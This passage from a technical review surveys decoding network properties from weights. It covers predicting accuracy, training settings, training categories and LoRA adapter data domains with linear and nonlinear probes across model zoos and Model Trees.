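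The linear predictor missed information in the overall distribution of the weights. Given only seven statistics for a whole CIFAR-10 network, the trees scored 0.914 and the linear predictor 0.186. This could happen if, for example, accuracy were highest when the weights were moderately spread out, because a linear predictor's output can only rise or only fall as the spread increases.

Another test suggests that the trees relied on fingerprints rather than on the computation the weights define. The team shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of 1,000 CIFAR-10 networks, and did the same with the biases. This scrambles the filters, so it would normally ruin a working classifier. Yet the trees' accuracy predictions changed by only 1.3 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 points when the team shuffled the last layer instead.

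Some of the fingerprints may be signs that training failed. On three of the four image collections, the most common test accuracy was around 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing among ten classes. All biases started at zero, and among CIFAR-10 networks trained with the optimisers Adam or RMSProp, the largest output bias stayed below 0.1 in every network that performed near chance and was above 0.1 in all the others. A predictor can therefore get part of its score by detecting networks that barely learned anything.

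The trees also predicted MNIST accuracy from the training settings alone, with an R² of 0.918. A weight decoder could therefore do quite well by detecting the settings from the weights and predicting the accuracy those settings usually give.

### Recovering how a network was trained

Eilertsen and colleagues tried to recover the training settings. They saved 20 snapshots of each of their 16,000 networks during training, 320,000 in all, and excluded from the decoding experiments any networks that had not learned anything useful. In one experiment, all the networks had the same architecture, with 92,868 parameters. A deep convolutional classifier took the whole weight vector as input and recovered the dataset, optimiser, activation function and initialisation method with fairly high accuracy. It also detected whether training had included randomly altered copies of the images. It did poorly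 only on batch size, the number of images per training step.

A linear classifier came close to the deep one on several of these properties, especially the dataset, optimiser and activation function. It was a support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundary to leave a wide margin between classes, and it took 480 layer statistics as input instead of the weights. Logistic regression, another linear classifier, did no better than guessing when Eilertsen and colleagues tried it on such statistics. Both methods choose from the same set of linear boundaries, so the difference in results comes from how they choose. One linear decoder's failure is therefore weak evidence that a property is not linearly decodable.

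To identify the dataset, the SVM relied most on how sharply neighbouring weights differ in the first layer's filters. These filters respond to simple features such as edges, and handwritten digits have different edges from photographs. The SVM could therefore identify the dataset from the look of its images, without any information about how the network distinguishes classes.

Eilertsen and colleagues also tested decoding from a small part of a network. They used 13,000 networks of varied architecture, with 20,000 to 390,000 parameters each, and gave the decoder 5,000 consecutive weights from a random position, about 5% of an average network. Deep classifiers with 12 convolutional and 6 fully connected layers still performed well compared with classifiers given the whole network. The classifiers predicted 11 properties, including architectural ones such as filter size, which was detectable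 even in the fully connected layers, which contain no filters.

Linear SVMs did poorly on the slices. They had only 16 statistics, and they could no longer link a statistic to a particular layer because a slice can come from any layer. An SVM with a curved boundary did better but was still far behind the deep classifiers on most properties. The initialisation method was the easiest property to detect from a slice, and its traces were still clear at the end of training.

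The third 2020 study, *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, tested whether a decoder could identify which of four learning algorithms had trained a network. Any of the four could train the same network to recognise spoken words, so identifying the algorithm would reveal nothing about words.

A Stanford team trained 1,056 networks, using four learning rules, ten architectures and four tasks, to find out which measurements neuroscientists would need to identify the brain's own learning rule. Two of the rules are standard: gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, and Adam. The other two were designed to be more biologically plausible. Feedback alignment sends error signals backwards through a separate set of random weights, and information alignment also trains those backward weights.

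At 21 points during training, the team recorded statistics of each layer's weights, its activations, and how its output responds to small changes in its input. The classifiers could therefore use data from throughout training, not just from the finished network. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, rarely confused the four algorithms. A linear SVM was less accurate than the forest with every kind of measurement. It did best with the weights or the input-output responses and worst with the activations. When it made mistakes, it tended to confuse Adam with gradient descent.

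The linear classifier, an SVM, depended more than the random forest on how each statistic changed during training. When the team averaged each statistic over the whole of training, the SVM's accuracy fell for every kind of measurement, while the random forest lost much less accuracy on weight statistics. Differences in how well the networks had learned do not fully explain the results, because the classifiers easily separated momentum from information alignment among networks with similar accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection.

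### Shared seeds

A computer generates a network's random starting weights from a number called a seed. Two networks with the same architecture, initialisation method and seed start with identical weights, so their hidden units correspond just as they do in a Model Tree. In *Hyper-Representations*, Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021) describe the Google population as having one fixed seed. If so, many of its networks may have started from rescaled copies of the same random numbers, and the results of linear classifiers on its raw weights are not a clean test of separate starts.

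Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022), in *Model Zoos*, built populations that make it possible to measure the effect of the seed. They trained 50,360 networks in 27 populations. In some populations, they repeated every combination of training settings with ten newly drawn seeds. In others, they used the same combinations but always with seeds 1 to 10, so the same starting weights recur in networks with, for example, different learning rates. Schürholt (2024), in a thesis also titled *Hyper-Representations*, reports how well linear models do on each kind. For MNIST, the results were:

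| Predicted property | Raw weights, new seeds | Raw weights, seeds 1–10 | Layer statistics, new seeds | Layer statistics, seeds 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation method | 42.6% | 94.3% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| Activation function | 45.5% | 81.2% | 78.5% | 76.8% |
| Test accuracy (R²) | −0.112 | 0.665 | 0.694 | 0.701 |

There were four initialisation methods and four activation functions, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. With new seeds, linear classifiers could decode both properties from raw weights, but only weakly, and predictions of test accuracy were worse than predicting a constant. With repeated seeds, the test networks shared starting points with networks used for fitting, and the raw-weight scores rose sharply. Layer statistics gave nearly the same results with new and repeated seeds.

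Other populations in the collection each contain 1,000 networks that differ only in their seed, and they allow a rough check of the sign-flip theory. Two of these populations were trained on CIFAR-10 with GELU activations, a smooth relative of ReLU, and two others on STL-10, another photograph collection, with tanh. All four used the same initialisation method, optimiser and learning rate. GELU networks lack the sign-flip symmetry of simple tanh networks, so a linear classifier should be able to decode more from their raw weights.

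The results fit this prediction. A linear model predicted accuracy from raw weights with an R² of 0.753 for the small GELU networks and 0.836 for the medium ones. The R² was only 0.178 for the small tanh networks and −1.12 for the medium ones. Predictions from layer statistics had an R² of at least 0.912 in all four cases. The images and the strength of regularisation also differed, so the activation function may not be the only cause.

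The theory assumes starting weights that are symmetric around zero, which four other tanh populations probably did not have. They used a different initialisation method, and their weights averaged between 0.07 and 0.23 after training, while the average for the STL-10 networks was almost exactly zero. This may be why raw weights gave an R² of 0.875 or more for each of the four populations, a result that seems to contradict the theory.

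These scores are also less impressive than they look, because the linear models were probably detecting mostly how long a network had trained. The linear models were tested on snapshots from different stages of training, and in each seed-only population except SVHN's, the networks finish training with similar accuracy.

Schürholt also tested the effect of unit order directly, using an algorithm to match the hidden units across networks as closely as possible. A linear model fitted to the raw weights of these aligned networks predicted the accuracy of other aligned networks with an R² above 0.9, though less well for larger networks and harder tasks. On networks whose units did not match, the R² often fell far below zero. The same happened on the networks used for fitting when Schürholt reordered their hidden units. When the model used layer statistics instead of raw weights, the R² for MNIST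 was 0.989 on aligned networks and 0.988 on reordered ones. The poor raw-weight scores agree with the near-chance result that Horwitz and colleagues got from a linear decoder on separately initialised networks.

Another way to deal with unit order is to learn a better description of the weights. Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth trained an encoder network, without labels, to compress weight vectors into shorter ones. Adding copies of each subject network with reordered units to the training data raised the R² of weight reconstruction from 0.492 to 0.729. A linear model then predicted accuracy from the compressed vectors, which are a nonlinear function of the weights, with an R² of about 0.90 for networks with 100 parameters and different seeds.

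### Unfamiliar kinds of network

Most of these results come from tests on the same kinds of networks used for fitting. The Google team also applied its boosted trees to networks trained on a different image collection. It used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a random one, to measure how well the predictions ranked the networks by accuracy. The values ranged from 0.60 to 0.80, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 for networks trained on the same collection. The predicted accuracies themselves were often far off, because networks reach much higher accuracy on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

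The team then ranked 216 much larger image classifiers using only statistics of the last layer, and τ for test accuracy was between 0.28 and 0.59. Some signs of successful training therefore appear in networks of different sizes trained on different images. These signs help predict accuracy, but a sign common to networks trained on digits and networks trained on photographs cannot show which of the two a network was trained on.

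The study of learning algorithms used 20,736 layers from 1,056 networks as separate examples, so a random split can put layers from one network in both the fitting and test sets. The Stanford team's tests on unseen architectures better indicate how the classifiers would perform on new networks. The random forest lost little accuracy in these tests, while the linear SVM was less consistent. Unseen tasks were harder, and the forest did worst when it was fitted on networks trained with labels and tested on networks trained without them, or fitted on deep networks and tested on the shallow ones trained on CIFAR-10.

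Girish Kumar and Najan (2026), in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, ran a stricter test with a linear model while looking for networks on which to try a rewiring control. They took 60 MNIST and 60 CIFAR-10 networks from the *Model Zoos* collection, with GELU, ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations. They used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to predict test accuracy from each layer's norms, quantiles and singular values.

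Girish Kumar and Najan fitted the model without any of the networks that used one activation function, then tested it on those networks. It did worse than always guessing the average accuracy of the networks used for fitting. On CIFAR-10, the model's average error was 0.194 (19.4 percentage points), compared with 0.153 for the constant guess. On MNIST, the errors were 0.0215 and 0.0157, respectively.

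The model did better on CIFAR-10 when all four activation functions could appear in both the fitting and test sets. Its error was then 0.0748, compared with 0.1218 for the constant. Guessing the average accuracy of networks with the same activation function reduced the error to 0.0861, about three-quarters of the improvement, without using any weights. Schürholt's results show that a linear model can often identify the activation function from layer statistics, so the regression could have got much of its improvement that way. But its error was 13% lower than that of the activation-function average, so the statistics did contain some further information about accuracy.

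On MNIST, the regression predicted less accurately than a constant guess, even when its training data included all four activation functions. Its error was 0.0159, compared with 0.0132 for the constant. The activation-function average had the lowest error, 0.0116. The Google team got an R² of 0.920 from a linear model on layer statistics, but its test was very different. It fitted the model to 15,000 networks, many of which had failed to learn. Girish Kumar and Najan had 60 networks, and a constant guess was off by only 1.3 percentage points on average, so there was little variation to predict.

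## Networks fine-tuned from a common starting point

A linear decoder that recovers little from the raw weights of separately initialised networks can do much better when the networks share a starting point. To test this, Horwitz and colleagues trained two populations of networks that began in different ways and tried to decode which image categories each network had learned.

### One shared epoch

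The experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Horwitz and colleagues reserved 50 random categories for the main task and trained a small image classifier, a ResNet9, on 25 of the others for one epoch. Then they created two populations of 500 ResNet9s. Each network learned to distinguish 25 categories drawn at random from the reserved 50. The networks in one population all started from the pre-trained classifier, so they form a Model Tree, while each network in the other started from its own random weights.

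A linear decoder predicted whether each network had trained on each of the 50 categories. Every network had trained on half of them, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The decoder was right 84.4% of the time for networks with a shared starting point and 50.2% of the time for networks with separate starting points.

However, one population had both common starting weights and an epoch of pre-training, while the other had neither. A third population, with common random weights and no pre-training, would show how much each contributes. Linear decoders did far better on the networks with repeated seeds, which had no pre-training, and this suggests that common weights help on their own. Schürholt and colleagues also found that networks with fixed seeds form clusters in weight space according to their initialisation method and activation function. But those are training settings, and the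 initialisation method changes the starting weights themselves, so it should be much easier to detect than a list of categories.

### Models from other trees

Horwitz and colleagues also pre-trained four different classifiers on the same 25 categories and grew a population from each. Fitting the decoder on more models from one tree improved its accuracy on that tree. Adding models from the other trees made it worse:

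| Trees used for fitting | Models used for fitting | Accuracy on the first tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 84.4% |
| 2 | 700 | 75.2% |
| 3 | 1,050 | 68.6% |
| 4 | 1,400 | 72.4% |

The models need to descend from the same weights, not just have similar training histories, since all four ancestors had trained on the same categories. Accuracy rose again with the fourth tree, but four scores are too few to show whether the increase is meaningful.

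The loss probably occurs because hidden units in different trees do not correspond, so coefficients that detect training on apples in one tree are useless in another. A linear decoder has only one coefficient for each position in the weight matrix, so it has to combine the patterns for all the trees in one list, and the patterns for other trees add noise to its scores on any given tree. Weight space has so many dimensions that patterns with little interference may well exist, so the loss may come from having too few models rather than from a limit on what linear decoders can express.

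Fitting a separate decoder for each tree worked better than fitting one for all of them. Using separate decoders requires knowing which tree a model belongs to, which is easy to determine. Horwitz and colleagues assigned each model to the tree with the nearest average weights and made no mistakes. Shin and colleagues studied three trees of vision transformers with identical architectures. They found the clusters without using labels, then assigned all 895 unseen models to the right cluster.

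Choosing the nearest average is a form of linear decoding. The squared distance from weights w to an average c is ‖w‖² − 2c·w + ‖c‖², and ‖w‖² is the same for every tree, so the choice depends only on a weighted sum and a constant. A linear decoder can therefore identify a model's ancestor perfectly in these populations. This is a risk when decoding tasks from weights, because if developers tend to use one ancestor for medical data and another for code, a decoder can identify the domain from the ancestor alone.

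A decoder restricted to one tree can still apply to many models. Horwitz and colleagues analysed about 250,000 Hugging Face models that list what they were fine-tuned from, and found that 20 trees contain half of them. The 196 trees with at least 100 models contain more than 70%.

### From one coefficient per weight to query vectors

Horwitz and colleagues built Model Jungle, a collection of larger networks that includes 4,000 image classifiers, 1,000 fine-tuned from each of four starting networks. One starting network is ResNet-101, a convolutional network. The other three are vision transformers with the same architecture but different pre-training. SupViT was trained on labelled images, while MAE and DINO were trained without labels. Each classifier was fine-tuned on a random 50 of the 100 CIFAR-100 categories for two to nine epochs, with a randomly chosen learning rate and other settings.

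The full linear decoder has 59 million coefficients for one 768 by 768 layer, and only about 700 models per tree are available for fitting. Horwitz and colleagues therefore designed a smaller decoder, ProbeX, around learned query vectors. In its linear form, it processes a weight matrix W as follows:

1. Multiply W by each of 128 query vectors u₁ to u₁₂₈. Each response Wuₗ has 768 entries.
2. Multiply every response by the same matrix Vᵀ, which reduces it to 128 numbers.
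3. Multiply each shortened response by a small matrix Mₗ, which is different for each query vector, and add up the results.
4. Multiply the sum by a matrix T to get 100 scores, one per category.

The whole calculation is

scores = T Σₗ Mₗ Vᵀ W uₗ

Fitting adjusts the query vectors and all the matrices together. Every step is linear in W, so the result is still a linear decoder. Its coefficient for row i, column j and category k is

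Aᵢⱼₖ = Σₙ Σₘ Σₗ Tₖₙ Mₙₘₗ Vᵢₘ Uⱼₗ

where the columns of U are the query vectors and Mₙₘₗ is the entry in row n and column m of Mₗ. Writing a three-dimensional array this way, as a small array multiplied by one matrix along each dimension, is called a Tucker decomposition. It reduces 59 million coefficients to 2.3 million free numbers, of which 2.1 million are in the matrices Mₗ. The saving comes from making all the categories share the same query vectors and the same V, so this form can express only some of the functions available to the full linear decoder.

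The standard version of ProbeX applies a ReLU to the shortened responses between steps 2 and 3. This makes the decoder a nonlinear neural network with one hidden layer, so its results are not evidence of linear decodability.

Horwitz and colleagues measured the effect of the ReLU on adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, where the decoder had to identify which of 170 categories an adapter was trained on. The full linear decoder was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 95.3% for ProbeX without the ReLU, which is a restricted linear decoder, and 97.3% for ProbeX with it. Most of the improvement therefore came from the restriction, which suggests that the full linear decoder was overfitting. The ReLU helped much more on categories missing from the fitting set, raising accuracy from 56.4% to 89.8%.

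### Results on Model Jungle

Later decoders keep the query vectors but apply them to more than W, since a small set of query vectors captures only part of the matrix. For example, with the single query u = (1, 0), the one-row matrices (1, 0) and (1, 1) both give a response of 1. Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026) address this in *What Linear Probes Miss* with MVProbe, a decoder that also queries the transpose Wᵀ and the Gram matrices WᵀW and WWᵀ. In the example, WᵀWu distinguishes the two matrices because it is (1, 0) for the first and (1, 1) for the second.

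Responses from Gram matrices can be on a very different scale from the others, so MVProbe standardises each set of responses by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardisation raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points across layers and architectures. It is also a nonlinear step, like MVProbe's Gram matrices and ReLU.

Shin and colleagues changed MVProbe's input instead of its structure. Their displacement probe, DSProbe, subtracts the ancestor's weights from W and the ancestor's Gram matrices from WᵀW and WWᵀ. A refined version, R-DSProbe, learns what to subtract, starting from the average of the fine-tuned models used to fit the probe.

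The table shows the share of correct yes-or-no answers about the 100 training categories. Guessing gives 50%. The linear scores come from Horwitz and colleagues, and the others from Shin and colleagues.

| Decoder | ResNet | SupViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full linear decoder | 71.3% | 66.3% | 66.6% | 61.4% |
| Weight statistics with boosted trees | 65.8% | 52.4% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| ProbeX, 512 query vectors | 89.9% | 89.2% | 77.0% | 69.9% |
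| MVProbe | 91.1% | 92.4% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| DSProbe | 96.8% | 95.9% | 83.8% | 77.9% |
| R-DSProbe | 97.3% | 96.5% | 85.2% | 79.1% |

Strictly, only the scores in the top row, between 61% and 71%, are evidence of linear decodability. They are well above chance, even though each category supplies just 2% of a model's training images. But the nonlinear decoders show that one layer contains much more information about the categories than the full linear decoder recovered. The Stable Diffusion result suggests that a restricted linear decoder might recover more of this information.

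Weight statistics were close to useless on the three transformers, although they had been informative about separately trained networks. Those networks differed in their image collections, or in their optimisers and activation functions. Here, all the models in a tree were trained on photographs from one collection, so the general look of the images cannot identify the categories. Decoding depends on which weights changed, and a layer's mean or quartiles do not contain that information.

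The information is also concentrated in different layers than in the earlier populations. In the Google team's networks, the last layer alone carried much of the linear signal about a network's accuracy. For the category lists in Model Jungle, Shin and colleagues found that decoding accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards both ends, including the final classifier.

A decoder with more parts also has more parameters to fit, so it can score higher even if the added parts capture nothing new. In tests by Heo and colleagues, quadrupling the number of query vectors in ProbeX raised its ResNet accuracy from 81.6% to 87.2%, a bigger gain than MVProbe then added. Shin and colleagues therefore gave ProbeX 512 query vectors to match the other decoders, which have four sets of 128.

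They used a similar control to test whether even higher-order products of the weights would help. Adding a third-order response, WWᵀWu, to MVProbe raised ResNet accuracy to 93.7%, but an equally large decoder without third-order responses reached 92.4%. On SupViT the two were nearly equal, and on MAE and DINO the control was more accurate. Adding both third- and fourth-order responses gave lower accuracy than the control on all three transformers. Distinguishing more matrices did not reliably help to identify the training categories.

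Shin and colleagues offer a different explanation for why Gram matrices are useful. Let H be the layer's input features and G the gradient of the loss with respect to them. After one small step of gradient descent, the Gram matrix changes by

WᵀW (after) − WᵀW (before) ≈ −η(GHᵀ + HGᵀ)

The change therefore reflects both how the training task would push the features and which features were active. This may make task information easier to find, but the evidence is mixed. When Shin and colleagues tested each kind of response separately, changes in the Gram matrices gave better results than the Gram matrices themselves on ResNet, SupViT and MAE, but worse on DINO.

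Even the best score concerns only the list of categories, not how a network tells them apart.

### Why subtracting the starting point helps

Subtracting a fixed reference from the weights raised DSProbe's accuracy by almost 6 points on ResNet, although it cannot increase the best accuracy available to a linear decoder with a bias. Part of the explanation is that DSProbe has a ReLU with no bias before it. Subtracting a reference R changes the response to a query vector u from Wu to Wu − Ru, which adds the same constant to every model's response. DSProbe then standardises the responses, multiplies them by a matrix and applies the ReLU. Given raw weights, the same decoder cannot add that constant before the ReLU.

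Shin and colleagues tested several references and gave the raw-weight decoder a freely adjustable offset for each response. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with MVProbe, in percentage points.

| Change to MVProbe | ResNet | SupViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a random matrix | +0.1 | −0.1 | +1.2 | −1.1 |
| Subtract the ancestor's weights | +5.7 | +3.5 | +2.6 | 0.0 |
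| Subtract the average fine-tuned weights | +4.3 | +3.1 | +3.6 | 0.0 |
| Subtract a learned reference | +6.2 | +4.1 | +4.0 | +1.2 |
| Add a free offset that starts at zero | 0.0 | +0.2 | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| Add a free offset that starts by cancelling the average | +5.6 | +2.5 | +2.0 | +0.6 |

The comparison between the two free offsets is the most informative, because both decoders can express exactly the same functions and differ only in where the fitting starts. Fitting did not reach the better solution on ResNet when the offset started at zero, but it kept almost all the gain when the offset started near that solution. This suggests that the failure came from the fitting procedure rather than from a lack of expressive power.

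Fitting may be hard because fine-tuning changes the weights so little. In the layers used, the average fine-tuned weights differ from the ancestor's by only 1.6% for ResNet, 1.8% for SupViT, 2.1% for MAE and 4.0% for DINO. Most of the response to a typical query vector is therefore the same for every model in the tree, and an offset that starts at zero has to grow large enough to cancel it. The gain from subtracting the ancestor's weights shrinks in the same order, from 5.7 points for ResNet to nothing for DINO. This pattern would be expected if fitting were the problem, but the comparison cannot establish that because it covers only four architectures, which also differ in other ways. Subtracting a random matrix does not help because it leaves the shared part of the response in place and adds another constant.

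Standardisation may also contribute. The standard deviation of a response to raw weights depends mostly on the ancestor, so it is similar for every model, but with displacements it depends on how far the model moved. If one model moved twice as far as another in the same direction, standardisation makes their responses equal. Learning rates in Model Jungle vary almost 17-fold, so standardisation could remove a lot of variation unrelated to the categories. It cannot be the whole explanation, because subtracting the ancestor's weights still improved accuracy by 0.6 to 3.3 points in a simpler decoder that queried only W and did not standardise.

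The choice of layer explains little of the gain from subtracting the ancestor's weights. Each decoder in the main comparison used the layer where it did best on validation models, and for ResNet these layers were far apart. When Shin and colleagues used the same layer for both inputs, subtraction still added 4.8 points on ResNet and 3.3 on SupViT.

The learned reference can start from the average of the fine-tuned models, so it does not need the ancestor's weights, but it does require knowing which models belong together. Accuracy dropped by 2.3 to 2.6 points when Shin and colleagues replaced 5% of a tree's fitting models with the most similar models from other trees, and by 3.6 to 5.3 points when they replaced 10%.

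### The same task in different models

In all these decoders, a coefficient or query vector has meaning only relative to one ancestor's hidden units. The same training data might still affect models with different ancestors similarly, even if their weight changes have nothing visible in common. Park and Cho (2026) looked for such an effect in *Platonic Task Arithmetic* by comparing changes in behaviour.

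Park and Cho used six vision–language models, which convert images and texts into vectors so that matching pairs have high cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They fine-tuned each model's image-processing part on eight tasks, including recognising satellite images, textures, cars and traffic signs. For a fixed set of images and category names, they recorded in a table how much fine-tuning changed the similarity between each image and each name. If the similarity between a photograph and the word "forest" rose from 0.20 to 0.28, the entry for that pair would be 0.08. The table has the same dimensions whatever the model's architecture, so they could compare tables from different models directly.

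The tables had a mean cosine similarity of 0.473 for different models fine-tuned on the same task, and 0.227 for one model fine-tuned on different tasks. A task therefore has a recognisable but only roughly similar effect on behaviour across models. If each table is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated part specific to the model, a similarity near 0.5 implies that the two parts are about equally large.

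The averages also hide some overlap between the similarities for different tasks and those for the same task. Two satellite-image tasks had a similarity of 0.573 within a model, higher than the average for the same task in different models. Cars and a collection of general scenes had a similarity of −0.149. The tables seem to reflect what the tasks have in common as well as which task was trained, so a classifier using them could confuse related datasets.

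The weight changes themselves do not carry over in this way. Park and Cho took a model's weight changes for two tasks and added them, at a quarter of their strength, to the original model. Accuracy rose from 58.7% to 78.5% on one task and from 58.0% to 79.1% on the other. When they added such changes to a separately pre-trained model with the same architecture, and so with weight matrices of the same size, accuracy changed by no more than 0.02 points.

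Similar behaviour can correspond to different weight changes even within one coordinate system. Park and Cho calculated two changes to one model's last layer, one that would approximately reproduce the model's own table and one that would approximately reproduce another model's, and compared them. On the car task, the similarity was 0.81 between the tables but only 0.07 between the calculated weight changes. Across all eight tasks, the averages were 0.59 for the tables and 0.39 for the weight changes. So a decoder could treat two networks as very different even though fine-tuning had changed their measured behaviour in much the same way.

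Successful decoding within a Model Tree therefore shows that training on a given category moves the weights of one ancestor in a consistent direction. It is not evidence that networks in general store a task in the same place or form. Correspondingly, ProbeX needs a new decoder for every new tree.

However, different trees can share part of the decoder. Shin and colleagues kept separate query vectors and projection matrices for each of the four trees but used the same later layers for all of them. Average accuracy fell by 2.8 points with raw weights and by 1.4 points with learned references. Apparently, the parts specific to each tree can translate its weights into a form that the shared layers can use. Fitting those parts still requires labelled models from that tree, so the method cannot decode the descendants of a new ancestor if none of them is labelled.

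## LoRA adapters and generalisation to unseen datasets

Every classifier in Model Jungle was trained on CIFAR-100, so decoder tests there don't cover classifiers trained on other image datasets. A practical decoder would need to work on models trained on datasets it wasn't fitted on. For example, someone who downloads an undocumented adapter may want to know whether it was trained on medical text, even if the decoder was fitted without that particular medical dataset. Rane tested this kind of generalisation with LoRA adapters for a small language model.

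### Known datasets and new ones

Rane trained two LoRA adapters for one base model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on each of 18 public datasets. Medicine, code and narrative prose had four datasets each, and mathematics and non-English text had three each. Every adapter had rank 16 and the same settings, and all but one run used 1.5 million tokens (words or word fragments), so the amount of data could not be used to identify the dataset. The two runs on each dataset used the same examples in a different order and with different starting values.

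Before training the adapters, Rane fixed the domain of each dataset, the test splits and the scoring script. The script then ran once on the full set of trained adapters, so the reported result could not be the best of several analyses. The classifier was a logistic regression on the 48 weight statistics.

To test dataset recognition, Rane gave the classifier one run from each dataset and used it to identify the dataset behind the other run. It got all 36 right (100%), compared with 5.6% for guessing. To test domain recognition, Rane held out both runs from one dataset, fitted the classifier to the remaining 34 runs and used it to predict the domain of the two held-out runs. Across all 18 datasets, it got 15 of 36 right (41.7%), compared with 20% for guessing.

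These tests are easy to confuse, because a classifier that recognises a dataset can also name its domain. In Rane's pilot experiment, the classifier predicted domains with 100% accuracy when the fitting data included another run on the same dataset, but a control with shuffled labels showed that it was only recognising datasets. Such a classifier can learn any grouping of the datasets, even one that puts medical exam questions with short stories.

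Rane ran the same tests on activations and on generated text, both of which require running the model on the 200 neutral prompts:

| Input to the classifier | Dataset of a second run | Domain of a new dataset | 95% interval for domain, resampling whole datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 100% | 41.7% | 19.4–63.9% |
| Activations | 100% | 61.1% | 41.7–80.6% |
| Outputs | 94.4% | 63.9% | 41.7–86.1% |

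Weights gave the worst results, although Rane had predicted that they would do best and outputs worst. Activations and outputs, with 22 and 23 correct predictions respectively, are too close to rank. Half of the 14 errors with activations were confusions between medicine and narrative prose, while the largest group of errors with outputs, four of 13, was between code and mathematics.

### Fifteen correct out of 36

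Fifteen correct predictions in 36 runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the runs are not independent. Random guessing would give 7.2 correct predictions on average, and if the runs were independent, it would give 15 or more only about once in 400 attempts. But the runs come in pairs. The two adapters in a pair learned from the same examples and have such similar statistics that the classifier can match them perfectly, so it will tend to give both the same answer, right or wrong.

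If it always did, the experiment would amount to only 18 guesses, and 15 correct runs out of 36 would correspond to 7.5 correct datasets out of 18. Random guessing would get at least eight datasets right about 1.6% of the time and at least seven right about 5% of the time. The result would still be better than expected from guessing, but chance would produce it more often than one time in 400.

Rane's confidence intervals show the same effect. Drawing 36 predictions at random from the original 36, allowing repeats, and recalculating the accuracy 1,000 times gives results whose middle 95% run from 25.0% to 58.3%. This excludes the 20% expected from guessing. Drawing 18 whole datasets instead, each with both of its predictions, gives 19.4% to 63.9%, which includes 20%. The second interval is 1.34 times as wide as the first, close to the ratio of about √2, or 1.41, expected if the two runs on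 each dataset were always both right or both wrong. The second run on each dataset therefore added little information about domains.

The 41.7% score is slightly more impressive because a classifier without any useful information could score below 20% on this test. Removing a dataset makes its domain rarer in the fitting data, so a classifier that always chose the most common remaining domain would get every dataset wrong. Rane still does not treat the weight result as established on its own, which seems right with only 18 datasets.

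Rane later trained a third adapter on each dataset, using a fresh sample of 1.5 million tokens. For 15 of the 18 datasets, a sample covers at most 26% of the data, so most of the examples were new. Dataset recognition from weights stayed at 100%. The weights must therefore reflect something that different samples from a dataset share, such as its format or vocabulary, rather than particular examples. Domain accuracy hardly changed, at 40.7% of 54 runs, with an interval based on whole datasets of 20.3% to 61.1%. The lower end is now just above chance, but there are still only 18 datasets.

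### What the weight statistics leave out

The 48 statistics mostly measure how far the weights moved, and none measures the direction of an update. Twelve summarise the sizes of the updates in different kinds of block, 24 describe how the total is spread over the layers, and eight are average singular values. The last four are overall quantities, such as the ratio between early and late layers.

Size and singular values cannot always distinguish matrix updates that do different things. For example, in a matrix with two inputs and two outputs, an update with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) changes how the first input affects the first output, while an update with rows (0, 0) and (0, 2) changes how the second input affects the second output. Both updates have size 2 and singular values 2 and 0.

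The 41.7% therefore applies only to these statistics, and a different description of the same weights might do better. Rane thinks weights most likely came last because the statistics leave out directions. Putterman and colleagues saw a comparable drop in performance when they replaced the full product BA with its singular values.

The statistics also depend on the adapter's rank. Rane trained ten more adapters at ranks 8 and 64, using one dataset from each domain, and used them to test classifiers fitted to rank-16 adapters from other datasets. The classifier using weight statistics identified the domain of three of the ten adapters, compared with six for activations and eight for outputs. The weight-statistics classifier labelled all five rank-64 adapters as medical. Sizes and singular values change with rank, so a difference in rank can resemble a difference in training data.

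Even when the fitting data included rank-16 adapters from the same dataset, the classifier got only four of the ten domains right. Ten adapters are too few for precise estimates, but the classifier gave the same answer for five different domains, which suggests a systematic shift. The perfect recognition of datasets at rank 16 therefore depends on all the adapters having the same rank.

### Clusters of styles and datasets

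Earlier work had suggested that adapters trained on similar content have similar raw weights. In *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson (2024) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the work of 140 artists. They trained 24 adapters per artist (3,360 in total), each on 15 randomly chosen pictures, and kept further adapters for testing.

They flattened the factors B and A from the feedforward layers into one vector per adapter. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, then reduced each vector to 149 numbers. A standard clustering algorithm sorted the adapters into 140 groups without using the artists' names. On test adapters, the groups matched the artists with an adjusted Rand index of 96.5%, where 100% is a perfect match and 0% is the average for random grouping.

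Adapters for the same artist shared 37% of their pictures on average, which could have made the search easier. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a search test with adapters that had no pictures in common with those in the database. Searching by weights worked about as well as searching by features of the original pictures. But every artist in the test was already in the database, so the test resembles Rane's third run on each dataset, which used new examples from a source already seen. The amount of data also affected the weights. Adapters fine-tuned on three pictures instead of 15 fell outside their artist's cluster, and a correction fitted on other three-picture adapters improved the search by about 5%.

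The clustering is surprising because the adapters had different random seeds. Many pairs of factors produce the same update, so raw factors from fresh random starts should not line up. The clustering is hard to explain unless the adapters shared some of their starting values.

Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025) got much worse results from flattened weights in *Delta Activations*. They fine-tuned three language models on legal, mathematical, medical, coding and common-sense data, training three adapters per domain for each model. They measured clustering with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when models are much closer to their own group than to any other and below 0 when they are closer to another group. Flattened adapter weights scored −0.043 on average. Recording only which 1% of parameters had changed the most gave a score of 0.190, and using changes in activations on five generic prompts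 gave 0.614.

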